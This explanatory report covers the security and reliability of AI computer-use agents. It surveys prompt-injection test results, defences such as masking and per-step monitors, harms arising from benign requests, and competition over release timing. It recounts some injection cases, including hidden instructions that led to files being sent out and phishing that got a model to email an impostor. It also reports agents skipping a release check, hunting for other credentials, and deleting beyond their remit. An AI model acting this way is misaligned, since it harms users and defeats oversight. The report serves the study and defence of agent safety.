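Anthropic published this comparison, and its own model came first, so some caution is sensible. The setup does not obviously favour Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and reached the others through their public services, which may have had some. The way the attacks were collected could still bias the results, because an attack tends to work best on the model it was written for. Anthropic says its figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable for that reason, since participants had attacked that model in the competition.

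The result for Muse Spark also applies to the model rather than to Meta's assistant, Muse, where an attack that fools the model still has to get past Sentinel.

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta publish

OpenAI, Google and Meta all publish less than Anthropic about hidden instructions, and their results are hard to compare. OpenAI led at first, publishing results for Operator in January 2025. By April 2026, its system card for GPT-5.5 had only one result, a score of 0.963 for resisting known attacks that arrive through connectors.

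The previous model had scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the failure rate rose about 18-fold, from 0.2% to 3.7%, though OpenAI did not describe the change as a step backwards. Customers could not tell from the score how the model would perform in a browser or against an attacker who adapts.

According to VentureBeat, Google called Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet" and reported that it resisted attacks better than earlier models, but gave no absolute attack success rate. Google also has not published the rate it measures for Chrome.

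In Meta's case, VentureBeat looked at the tools that accompany the company's open Llama models. One filters incoming text, and another checks whether the agent is still following its task. Together they cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks. These figures are useful to programmers who want to install the tools, but they do not cover Muse.

A company that publishes its attack success rate risks an unflattering headline that it could avoid by not publishing one. VentureBeat built its article around the 31.5% for Opus 4.8, although it argued that the figure was to Anthropic's credit. Until developers agree on a common test, or customers insist on one, developers will have an incentive to say little. The 28-scenario benchmark could become that test, since several developers helped to build it.

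VentureBeat advises companies to ask which figure applies to their own product. Programmers who build on Claude directly do not get the full set of safeguards that Anthropic uses in Cowork and Chrome, so they should not rely on the rate measured with those safeguards. VentureBeat also recommends that companies run their own attacks before using any agent and set a pass mark in advance.

### Is browser injection nearly solved?

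After Anthropic published the July results, The Decoder ran an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article noted that the attack success rate was zero only with auto mode on.

The headline has reasonable support. Professional attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios that the model had never seen in training, and every attempt failed. They also failed against Mythos 5, which is easy to fool without safeguards, so the result does not depend on one unusually resistant model. The two layers of auto mode check different things, and an attack has to get past both.

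Some independent evidence supports this. Researchers at the Tübingen AI Center ran ten attacks they considered hard against Claude through Anthropic's API, with its default safety classifiers. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) reports that Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. But ten attacks is a small sample, and a model that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of resisting them all.

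The desktop test is the strongest reason for doubt, because Opus 4.5 also had a perfect score there until Gray Swan improved the attacker. Red-teamers who know how auto mode works and can study what it blocks may find ways around it that nobody tried in July. Anthropic usually invites outsiders to attack its latest model in a live competition with prizes, but it was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the card.

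Sonnet 5's results also show why one test is not enough. It had the lowest attack success rate of the four models in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, but two of the ten Tübingen attacks succeeded against it. In both cases, a phishing email came from an address that resembled a colleague's, and Sonnet 5 sent the sales report to the impostor. The request was close to what the user wanted done, so a filter had no unusual command to detect. Many office tasks are open to this kind of attack.

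An attacker may also exploit the system around the model. Days after Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor put a document with hidden instructions in a folder connected to Cowork. VentureBeat reported that Claude then sent out confidential files without anyone's approval. The files left through a connection to Anthropic's servers that Cowork's isolated environment allowed. The attack worked with Opus 4.5, which had received a perfect score in desktop tests two months earlier.

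Even taken at face value, a result of no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is consistent, at 95% confidence, with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Anthropic notes that real attackers do not know exactly how their target is set up and risk detection if they keep trying, but also that one malicious page can reach every agent that reads it.

The evidence supports the claim that Claude in a browser, with auto mode on, is much harder to attack successfully than it was in 2025, when about one attack in nine succeeded in the Chrome pilot even with safeguards. To justify the headline's "nearly solved", outsiders who know the defences would need to get a similar result after attacking the finished product over several months. The claim would also have to exclude the desktop, where Opus 5 still failed in one scenario of 14 and Anthropic reported no results for auto mode.

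### A defence that hides most of the screen

Seip and colleagues tried to make hidden instructions harmless instead of teaching a model to recognise them. They built on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. One model plans and clicks but never sees text that a stranger could have written, while the other reads everything but cannot act.

This is difficult on a screen, because a single screenshot can contain both the browser's own buttons and a stranger's comment. Their system therefore masks the whole page or document, then uncovers only the parts that the operator of the site or program controls, such as menus. It identifies these parts with rules based on the accessibility data that screen readers use. If a rule is missing, the planner gets too little information and may fail at the task, but the attacker's text stays masked. The system also blocks clicks and typing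 in the masked areas.

Many tasks depend on something a stranger wrote. Suppose the user wants to send a report to a colleague whose address appears in an incoming email:

1. The planner asks the reading model for an email address. The reading model can return only an address, and the planner cannot see it yet.
2. The system compares the address with the user's contact book, which the sender of the email cannot change.
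3. If the address matches, the planner can see it and use it. If an impostor supplied it, the match fails and the report stays where it is.

The researchers tested the new system with two planning models, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 185 tasks that contained attacks. On the two harder sets, attackers succeeded in 38% to 46% of tasks against an ordinary agent and in none against the new system.

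With Qwen, task completion on one of the harder sets fell only from 95.4% to 86.2%, but the loss was much larger in everyday work with no attacker. On 36 OSWorld benchmark tasks, an ordinary agent completed 21 (58.3%) with either model, while the protected agent completed 11 (30.6%) with Qwen and 14 (38.9%) with GPT-5.6 Luna. On another 99 harmless web tasks, completion fell from about 91% to about 50%. Successful tasks also used 4.2 to 7.5 times as much text processing, depending on how much the system could reuse, which makes the protected agent more expensive to run.

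An earlier defence of the same type had also stopped every attack, but it completed only three of the 36 OSWorld tasks, so this approach now prevents fewer tasks from being completed. Much of the remaining loss comes from masking too much of the screen. In a separate check of 160 screens, the system never revealed free text that a stranger could have written, but it hid between 62% and 77% of the elements that were safe to show.

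The masking system's zero success rate is a different kind of evidence from Anthropic's. Auto mode stopped the attacks that the red-teamers tried, but a new attack might get through. The masking system should stop even attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as its rules label the screen correctly and its trusted sources remain trustworthy. However, it does not prevent the agent from accidentally disclosing private information, for example in a public post, and the user has to list trusted websites and contacts before starting.

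Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the task. If a single successful attack could empty an account, a company might accept an agent that fails at half of its jobs, because a person can finish what the agent leaves undone. Few people would accept that failure rate for ordering groceries. An agent with this defence also cannot do some tasks at all. If a user asks for a laptop that meets a certain condition, the only evidence that it does may be the seller's description, which the planner is not allowed to read.

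## Tests of ordinary use: harm without an attacker

Operator put the wrong date on a medication reminder, and a Meta employee said Muse booked a non-refundable stay without permission. Both assistants were working on harmless requests and nobody had attacked them, so stopping every hidden instruction would not have helped in either case.

Faults like these are harder to test for than attacks. A tester can check whether an attack achieved its goal, but an ordinary request usually goes well and, when it doesn't, can go wrong in ways nobody thought to list.

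### How a harmless request ends in harm

Often the request leaves something out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own staff. One user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. Claude set about deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Another user asked it to "cancel my job", and Claude tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

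An agent can also misread the screen and click Delete instead of Save, even when it understands that the user wants to keep the file.

In other cases the agent tries to get around an obstacle it should have respected. When a check stopped Claude from releasing software, Claude tried again with an option that skips the check. After a login error, it searched the computer for other credentials it could use.

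Better vision should make misclicks rarer, but it does little to help with vague requests. A more capable agent may also be better at getting around obstacles.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, describe a case that began as an ordinary task from the OSWorld benchmark:

1. A user asks the agent to create an account with limited access on a Linux computer. The account uses SSH, a standard way to log in to such a computer remotely. The researchers have changed the benchmark's wording slightly, but the request is still harmless.
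2. The agent opens the SSH settings, some of which can apply either to one account or to the whole machine.
3. It concludes that the task requires password login and switches this on for the whole machine. The user wanted a change to one account.
4. The computer now accepts passwords for other accounts too, which is weaker protection than the cryptographic keys SSH can require instead.

The agent changed the setting it intended to change, and a user who tried only the new account would probably never notice.

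### Rewording a request until it goes wrong

Jones and colleagues built a system called AutoElicit to find cases like this one. Given an ordinary task, a language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur and alters the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely. Other models discard proposals that are unrealistic or explicitly request the harm. The researchers spent a few hundred dollars to produce 361 altered instructions from 66 OSWorld tasks.

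The agent then carries out an instruction on a test computer, and a model reviews what it did. If nothing unsafe happened, AutoElicit rewrites the instruction and tries again, up to ten times. The table shows the share of starting instructions that led to unsafe behaviour when GPT-5 did the rewriting.

| Agent | Operating-system tasks | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
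| Operator | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 86.7% |

With Haiku, about one in ten starting instructions led to harm that the reviewing model rated high or critical. Vague requests to clean something up were a common trigger, because the agents deleted more than the user intended.

Operator had carried out 16 of the operating-system tasks five times each in their original wording without harm, but AutoElicit found a rewording of each that led to harm. A developer who tests only one wording of a task therefore learns little about how the assistant will behave when users word the task differently.

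AutoElicit searches for failures, so these percentages are not the rates a user would face. The reviewing model also overcounts harms, since people confirmed only 79.5% of those it reported in the samples they checked. For Opus 4.5 on the most severe operating-system cases, the reviewing model counted harm in 93.3% and people confirmed 56.7%. Some of the rejected cases may still have been harmful, because people also rejected a case if the reviewing model had misjudged the agent's reasoning.

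The table does not show that Opus is less safe than Haiku, because the researchers selected the tasks differently. For Haiku and Operator, they left out tasks that had caused harm in their original wording, but for Opus they used a random sample of the instructions. For every agent, they also excluded plain mistakes such as misclicks because they expect better models to fix those, although users are exposed to these mistakes too.

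The same instructions can cause failures in different models. The researchers took 117 instructions that people had confirmed led to harm with Haiku or Opus and gave them to seven other agents. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions led to unsafe behaviour in at least one of three runs. A developer could therefore start testing its own agent with instructions that led to unsafe behaviour in another company's agent.

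### Harmless instructions in a dangerous setting

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 handwritten tasks in which the instruction is harmless and the danger comes from the setting or the result. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward a document to someone outside the company without mentioning that it contains confidential passwords. Each agent attempted every task three times, and the researchers counted a task as harmful if any run caused harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm in 73.0% of tasks and Opus 4.5 in 48.0%. Six open models each exceeded 90%.

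Counting the worst of three runs gives an agent a higher failure rate than a single run would. For Opus the difference is modest: it failed at least once on 144 tasks and all three times on 89 of those, so its failure rate for a single run must lie between about 36% and 42%. Faults that repeat this reliably are the easiest for a developer to find before release.

A larger problem for this section is that many of the tasks involve an attacker. More than half contain a phishing page, a risky or illegal website, or a deceptive pop-up, and others contain malware. The 25 tasks about leaking data seem closest to ordinary office work. Sonnet leaked data in 23 of them and Opus in 11.

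When Claude refused a task, it nearly always did so at the first step, so it rarely refused when a danger appeared later. Sometimes the agent recognised the problem and carried on. Opus, for example, identified one website as a gambling site but still wrote a trading guide for it.

In some systems, one model splits a task into small steps and another carries them out. Sonnet caused harm in 92.7% of tasks when it worked inside such a system, up from 73.0% on its own. A single step, such as typing a username, can look harmless even when it is part of a harmful task. On 43 tasks that Sonnet usually refused, giving it the list of steps instead of the user's request raised the share that ended in harm from 27.9% to 79.1%.

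Ding and colleagues also tested MirrorGuard, a monitor that examines the screen and the agent's reasoning at each step. On 50 especially difficult tasks, it cut one open model's rate of harm from 100% to 24%. But it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary, harmless tasks, and few people would keep an assistant that refused so often.

### Checking each step before it happens

In *When Actions Go Off-Task*, Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the agent without stopping the job. Their system, DeAction, examines each action before the agent carries it out. A quick check approves steps that clearly belong to the task, such as opening the mail program to send an email. For anything else, a language model looks for hidden instructions on the screen, works out what the action would do, predicts the consequences and compares them with the user's request. If the action is off-task, DeAction explains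 why and the agent proposes another.

People labelled 2,264 actions as on-task or off-task. The best version of DeAction caught 76.8% of the off-task actions, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. However, 44% of the labelled actions were off-task, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. If only one action in 100 were off-task, about nine in ten alarms would be false at the same error rates.

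False alarms do less damage with DeAction than with MirrorGuard, because the agent can try again without troubling the user. In live tests with three agents, DeAction flagged 16% of steps, and the agent moved on to an acceptable action in 78% of those cases. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 42.9% to 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rose from 26.0% to 30.7% for OpenAI's agent. The checks took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds per step, or about a quarter of the time.

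It is less clear how much accidental harm DeAction prevents. The live tests measured resistance to hidden instructions, which improved greatly, and completion of ordinary tasks, but not harm during those tasks. Only 210 of the labelled actions were harmful steps taken without an attack. Such steps are so rare that the researchers inserted some artificially, and DeAction detected harmful steps of this kind less reliably than obedience to an attacker.

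### Stopping at critical points

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of small open models that Microsoft researchers trained to operate a browser and to pause at "critical points", the few steps where the agent needs the user. A critical point occurs when the agent lacks information from the user, when the task is ambiguous, or when the next step is irreversible and the user has not authorised it. The model card for the previous version, *Fara 7B*, lists everyday examples such as entering personal information, completing a purchase, sending an email and signing in to an account.

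Whether the agent should pause depends on what the user has already provided. "Please book me a flight" contains no dates, passenger details or permission to pay, so Fara-1.5 should ask for the missing information as each page requires it, then ask again before submitting. If the user supplies a name, email address, phone number and topic for a contact form and adds "Submit it", the agent should do so without pausing. Awadallah and colleagues distinguish eight such situations, according to whether the user has provided permission, task details and the necessary personal information.

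The models learned from recorded runs by a stronger agent, and the researchers rejected any run that crossed a critical point without approval. *Fara-7B* (2025) describes how training also corrected for stopping too early. If the agent tried to stop with the task unfinished and no critical point reached, the training system overrode the stop and made the agent continue.

Fara-7B always stopped at a critical point and left the final step to the user. Fara-1.5 asks for approval and then completes the step. This is more useful, but a misunderstood approval can lead to an unwanted purchase. To let the agent practise without real consequences, the researchers built six imitation services, including an email program and a calendar.

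The original version of the WebTailBench benchmark penalised an agent for stopping at a page asking for customer details, even when it could continue only by inventing personal information. Training an agent to score well on that version would have taught it to make things up. The revised version counts stopping there as a success.

Awadallah and colleagues report that Fara-1.5 stops at critical points about as often as Fara-7B did. That reassures a developer who is upgrading, but a customer needs to know how many purchases go through without the agent asking first. OpenAI's figures are more useful for this. Operator and ChatGPT agent each asked for confirmation in just over nine in ten of the cases where they should have. Developers publish even less about how often agents ask when they don't need to.

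Critical points also do not cover every harm. The SSH change was reversible and involved no purchase or message, so an agent that pauses only before irreversible steps might make it without asking.

### Whether people read what they approve

Anthropic had earlier reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, but that figure did not show whether users were careless or the prompts were harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97% and reports an experiment that helps to settle the question. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, in each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which the computer would not run even if approved.

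The testers rejected the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

If Operator's users were no more attentive than these testers, confirmations would have caught fewer than two of the 13 mistakes in OpenAI's first test, far short of the company's 90% estimate.

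That comparison is rough, and there are reasons to think people would do better with Operator. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A terminal command is also harder to judge than a checkout page with a price and an address. And Anthropic, which wanted to remove the prompts, commissioned the study.

Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and give users a whole course of action to consider. This supports asking users once, at an important point, as Google's phone agent does when it fills a shopping basket and leaves the user to place the order.

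Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers to Claude Code in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It noted that the published data covered only Claude Code. There is therefore less evidence about an assistant that clicks through someone's email.

### Fewer prompts and more missed errors

When Anthropic's engineers built auto mode, they measured the downside of interrupting users less often. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a second reasons about the blocked actions and releases those that seem acceptable. The engineers tested both filters on 10,000 real actions by staff and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

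| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both filters | 0.4% | 17% |

The second filter cuts needless blocks from 85 to four per 1,000 harmless actions, but it raises the number of overeager actions missed from about seven to 17 per 100. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because the engineers had only 52 overeager actions to test. The true rate could be from about 8% to 30%, at 95% confidence.

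In most of the misses the engineers examined, the filter identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise Claude to overwrite the shared version, though it could be read that way. Both the agent and the filter misinterpreted such vague requests.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. It recommends that people still review high-stakes changes themselves.

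### What a staged release can find

Suppose an agent does serious harm in one task in 10,000. If a developer tests it on 1,000 tasks, the chance of seeing that harm at least once is 1 − 0.9999^1,000, or about 10%.

| Tasks | Chance of at least one case | Expected number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 100 |

A small preview can reach the third row. A thousand people who each try 30 tasks would be enough, with about three harmful incidents among them. A developer who skips the preview and releases the product to everyone will find the same fault, but it may harm about 100 people in the first million tasks.

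This arithmetic assumes that users notice and report every case. If they report only one in ten, the developer needs about 300,000 tasks for the same 95% chance of hearing about the fault. The user with the new SSH account would have had nothing to report. To find faults that users don't notice, a developer has to look at what changed on the computer. Awadallah and colleagues do this in their imitation services by comparing the database before and after a task to check that the agent made the intended change and no other. A similar comparison on a test computer would have exposed the SSH setting even if the new account worked.

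AutoElicit can find rare faults without waiting for them to occur by chance, but it cannot measure how common they are. It therefore works best when followed by a preview. A developer can search for wordings that lead to harm, fix the faults found, and then use the preview to count how often the remaining faults occur with the wordings people actually use. The search takes few enough resources to repeat whenever the model changes.

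Early results from a preview may also make confirmation prompts look more effective than they will be later. Anthropic's testers caught about three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as they did after 50 prompts, so users who are new to an assistant may protect themselves better than they will a month later. A developer could measure this during the preview by planting fake dangerous requests, as Anthropic's vendor did. It should also avoid removing prompts in the same week as it admits more users, because if accidents then increase, it will be hard to tell which change caused them.

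## How competition affects when these assistants are released

If a developer spends another three months testing an assistant, its rivals can use that time to win customers. In theory, this can push every developer into testing too little. It is hard to tell whether this has happened, because companies rarely publish their test schedules, and several have held products back while rivals were already selling theirs. Companies that run shops and apps also affect what an assistant can do after its release, and some have tried to block assistants altogether.

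### Two firms and one extra round of tests

An invented example shows how rivalry could shorten testing. Firms A and B have each built an assistant, and each can release it now or first spend several months on extra tests. If one firm releases before the other, it earns $10 million and the second earns nothing. If both release at the same time, each earns $5 million. Each firm also expects to lose $5 million on incidents if it skipped the extra tests and $1 million if it ran them.

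If both firms test, each ends up with 5 − 1 = 4. If both release early, each ends up with 5 − 5 = 0. If only A releases early, A ends up with 10 − 5 = 5 and B with 0 − 1 = −1. In the table, A's result comes first.

| | B tests | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| A releases early | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A does better by releasing early. It makes 5 instead of 4 if B tests, and 0 instead of −1 if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so both release early and make nothing, although each would have made 4 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

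Now raise the expected loss from an untested release from 5 to 7.

| | B tests | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 4, 4 | −1, 3 |
| A releases early | 3, −1 | −2, −2 |

Whatever B does, A now does better by testing (4 instead of 3, or −1 instead of −2), and the same is true for B. The rivalry is as strong as before, since releasing early still brings in 5 more than waiting, but skipping the tests now adds 6 to the expected losses. Testing becomes the better choice when the expected loss from an untested release reaches 6.

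Only the losses that a firm bears itself affect when it chooses to release. If incidents cause losses of 7 in total but users bear 2 of that, the firm bears 5 and releases early. Anthropic, Google and Meta all hold users responsible for what their assistants do, which shifts some of the losses to users.

The size of the reward for being first also matters. If it is 8 instead of 10 and the loss from releasing without testing is 5, A's best choice depends on B. If B tests, A makes 4 by testing too and only 3 by releasing early. If B releases early, A should do the same. The firms can therefore end up both testing or both releasing early, depending on what each expects the other to do.

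The example simplifies earlier work on AI races. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and can move faster by neglecting safety. They find that the danger can increase when there are more teams, when the teams are more hostile to each other, and when they know more about each other's capabilities. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue that companies can more easily cooperate to escape such a race when they trust each other, gain a lot from joint caution and lose little if a rival doesn't cooperate.

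Assistants fit the model only loosely. Customers can use two of them or switch, so coming second is rarely worth nothing.

### OpenAI's delay and Anthropic's urgency

In early January 2025, Anthropic had been offering computer use to programmers for more than two months, but OpenAI had not yet released its own agent, Operator. The technology news site The Information reported that concerns about prompt injection had delayed Operator, according to a 7 January update to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's first browser agent "Operator" this week* (2024).

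Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude surprised some OpenAI staff, Landymore reports in *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*. Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and advised programmers to keep Claude away from sensitive data. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said his company would have received "tons of hate" for a similar release.

This episode supports the race argument in one respect, since the company that worried less about prompt injection released first. But OpenAI waited while a rival had the market to itself, which a company in a prisoner's dilemma should not do. The two products also carried different risks, since Anthropic's was for programmers and OpenAI's was for ordinary subscribers.

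It is unclear how long OpenAI delayed Operator. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that OpenAI planned to release it in January, and OpenAI did, so any postponement probably came before that report. OpenAI also released Operator before it had solved the problem. In the company's own test, 23% of the attacks still succeeded against the final model.

In August 2025, VentureBeat contrasted Anthropic's Chrome pilot for 1,000 people with the "more aggressive" approach of OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI had opened Operator to all its Pro subscribers, and in April Microsoft had added computer use to Copilot Studio, a tool businesses use to build their own agents. SiliconANGLE described Anthropic as following other companies' products, including browser assistants from Perplexity and Google.

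Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* said that browser agents were already emerging, "making this work especially urgent". In context, "this work" seems to mean making those agents safe, but VentureBeat took the statement to suggest that Anthropic felt compelled to enter the market despite unsolved safety problems. The statement shows that Anthropic was watching its rivals, but not that it dropped a test because of them. The pilot's limit of 1,000 users also makes a rush for market share seem less likely, although the pilot gave Anthropic a product it could expand quickly.

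### Apple cuts integration from four weeks to two

The most direct evidence that competition affects a schedule comes from Apple. According to November 2026 reports based on reporting by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, Apple has changed how it develops iOS 28, the next version of its iPhone software. It used to alternate four weeks of writing code with four weeks of integration, in which engineers combine their work and get it to run together. In the first phase of iOS 28, it has lengthened coding to six weeks and cut integration to two, according to Adnkronos.

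Adnkronos links the change to Apple's wish to turn Siri into an assistant that pursues a goal without waiting for each instruction, as Meta's Muse does. iLounge reports that Apple's new chief executive, John Ternus, told staff in a closed meeting that software work had to go faster. Siri could become such an assistant as early as 2027.

The cycle still takes eight weeks, but integration now gets two of them instead of four. That could be risky for an assistant that works across apps, because some faults, such as sending a message to the wrong contact, may appear only when Mail, Contacts and Messages run together.

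Both reports support the claim that competition has reduced integration testing at Apple, but they do not yet show that Apple will release a less safe Siri. Apple may run its attack tests separately, and it can still find and fix faults in later phases or in public betas. Both reports are also second-hand, and neither gives a number for any tests Apple has dropped.

### Releases side by side

| Firm | First release to outsiders | Wider or later release | Most recent step |
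|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024: programmers | December 2025: Chrome extension on all paid plans | March 2026: desktop control for Pro and Max; November 2026: business plans |
| Google | December 2024: trusted testers of Mariner | February 2026: selected apps on a few phones | November 2026: Mac desktop |
| OpenAI | January 2025: Operator for US Pro subscribers | July 2025: ChatGPT agent | September 2026: Dots |
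| Microsoft | April 2025: Copilot Studio for businesses | October 2025: limited preview in Edge | |
| Perplexity | Summer 2025: Comet browser | | |
| ByteDance | December 2025: preview on one phone | September 2026: consumer version, phone control in beta | |
| Meta | September 2026: Muse for US adults | November 2026: UK adults | |
| Apple | September 2026: Siri AI beta | | |

Several of these dates fall close together, but that alone does not show that one firm was reacting to another. Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* noted that Google, Perplexity and OpenAI announced agents within two days in January 2025. Bloomberg had reported OpenAI's January plan two months earlier, so the other announcements that week cannot explain OpenAI's timing. In September 2026 Meta, Apple, ByteDance and OpenAI released assistants within three weeks, but Apple normally updates its iPhone software in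 September, and OpenAI presented Dots at a developer conference, which companies schedule well in advance.

Firms may also release similar products around the same time because the technology has become good enough for all of them at once. Showing that competition shortened testing would require comparing a firm's planned tests and release date before a rival's announcement with its revised plan afterwards. Outsiders can make a before-and-after comparison for at least one part of Apple's work, but they have little more than the dates for the other firms in the table.

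Release dates alone do not show whether competition affected a decision to release. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI said it would extend Operator to Plus, Team and Enterprise subscribers only when confident of its "safety and usability at scale", according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*. In July it gave ChatGPT agent to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, although the new model resisted one type of data theft less well than the latest Operator. Competitors may have influenced that decision, but OpenAI also restricted what the agent could reach and may have judged the complete product safe enough.

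Releasing early brought OpenAI less than it had hoped. The Information reported that around launch, about four million paying subscribers, or 11% of them, used ChatGPT agent weekly, but that it missed an internal goal of use by 10% of all weekly ChatGPT users. Within months the agent had fewer than one million paying users, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users*, which attributed the drop mainly to confusion about what the product was for. Meta released Muse more than a year after ChatGPT agent, and it had over ten million downloads by mid-November 2026. Downloads and weekly users measure different things, but Meta clearly gained more from a late release than the zero in the invented example.

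But firms decide based on what they expect, and OpenAI did not have these figures in July 2025. If developers now believe a lead is worth less, they have more reason to finish testing.

### Waiting, selling safety and sharing tests

Several companies have delayed products despite competitive pressure. Apple spent more than two years on the new Siri while rivals released agents, Meta held Muse back for five months as OpenClaw spread, and OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra the day before it launched Dots, a competitor to Muse. Microsoft's withdrawal of Recall is a weaker example because no rival was selling anything quite like it.

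These delays show that rivalry doesn't always decide the release date. A company will wait if it expects an early release to harm it enough, as in the second version of the example. The delays are weaker evidence against the claim that rivalry shortens testing. Meta spent five extra months on Muse's security, but it might have spent ten without competitors.

Competition can also reward testing if customers want a safer product. In November 2025 Anthropic advertised Claude Opus 4.5 as setting "a new standard in robustness to prompt injections". By late August 2026 it had made its Chrome extension generally available, and much of the announcement was about the extension's defences. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* repeated the zero attack success rate for Opus 5 with all safeguards on and gave a rate of 0.3% for another model, Fable 5.

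The same announcement reported that, against the same attacks by professional red-teamers, the best safeguards of November 2025 lowered the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%. When Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers that month, it had cited a rate of 1.4%, measured with an easier test. Customers who chose the product for its safety could not have known how much the result depended on the test. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the later figure, but a company that competes on safety scores benefits from any test that gives it a good score, even an easy one.

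A shared test, such as the 28-scenario benchmark that several developers helped to build, would make such claims easier to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic briefly gave each other access to their models for safety testing, as Zeff reported in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (2025). Such cooperation could help most when each firm would test if it trusted the other to test too. Firms learn from it how careful their rivals are, whereas the information that increases the danger in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model is about capabilities.

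The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief on agent security describes practices that developers already share, such as limiting an agent's access to what a task needs. It also lists standardised benchmarks as an unsolved problem, both for attacks and for reliability on sensitive tasks when nobody is attacking. The brief is good evidence that rivals exchange methods, but sharing methods does not commit them to the same standard for release. A developer can follow the same practices as its rivals and still release too soon.

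### Amazon against Comet and Muse

Other companies can limit an assistant after its developer has released it. Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to have its assistant identify itself through a "user-agent string", a label that browsers send to websites and that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon also says Perplexity agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024 and later broke the agreement by disguising its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

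Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even if the customer had given theirs.

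The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban on 4 August. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". The court therefore considered the customers to be the ones using Amazon's computers. Retail Insight Network reported that the judges limited the ruling to the facts of the case and set no general rule for AI agents. The court left the decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

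Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied more on contract law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, it had begun blocking Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Amazon also objected that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its shopping pages.

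The complaint about login details reflects a real security concern. Despite Meta's safeguards, NebuSec later read passwords stored in Muse. Comet was vulnerable too, and Brave had published its attack on the browser more than two months before Amazon sued.

The complaint about recommendations is commercial. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reported Perplexity's argument that Amazon objects to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. If security were Amazon's only concern, it could admit agents that identify themselves, protect passwords and stop before payment. Instead, it claims the right to decide whether to deal with an agent at all, and compares itself to a restaurant that may refuse to appear in a delivery app. A commercial motive is therefore likely, though the security risks are still real.

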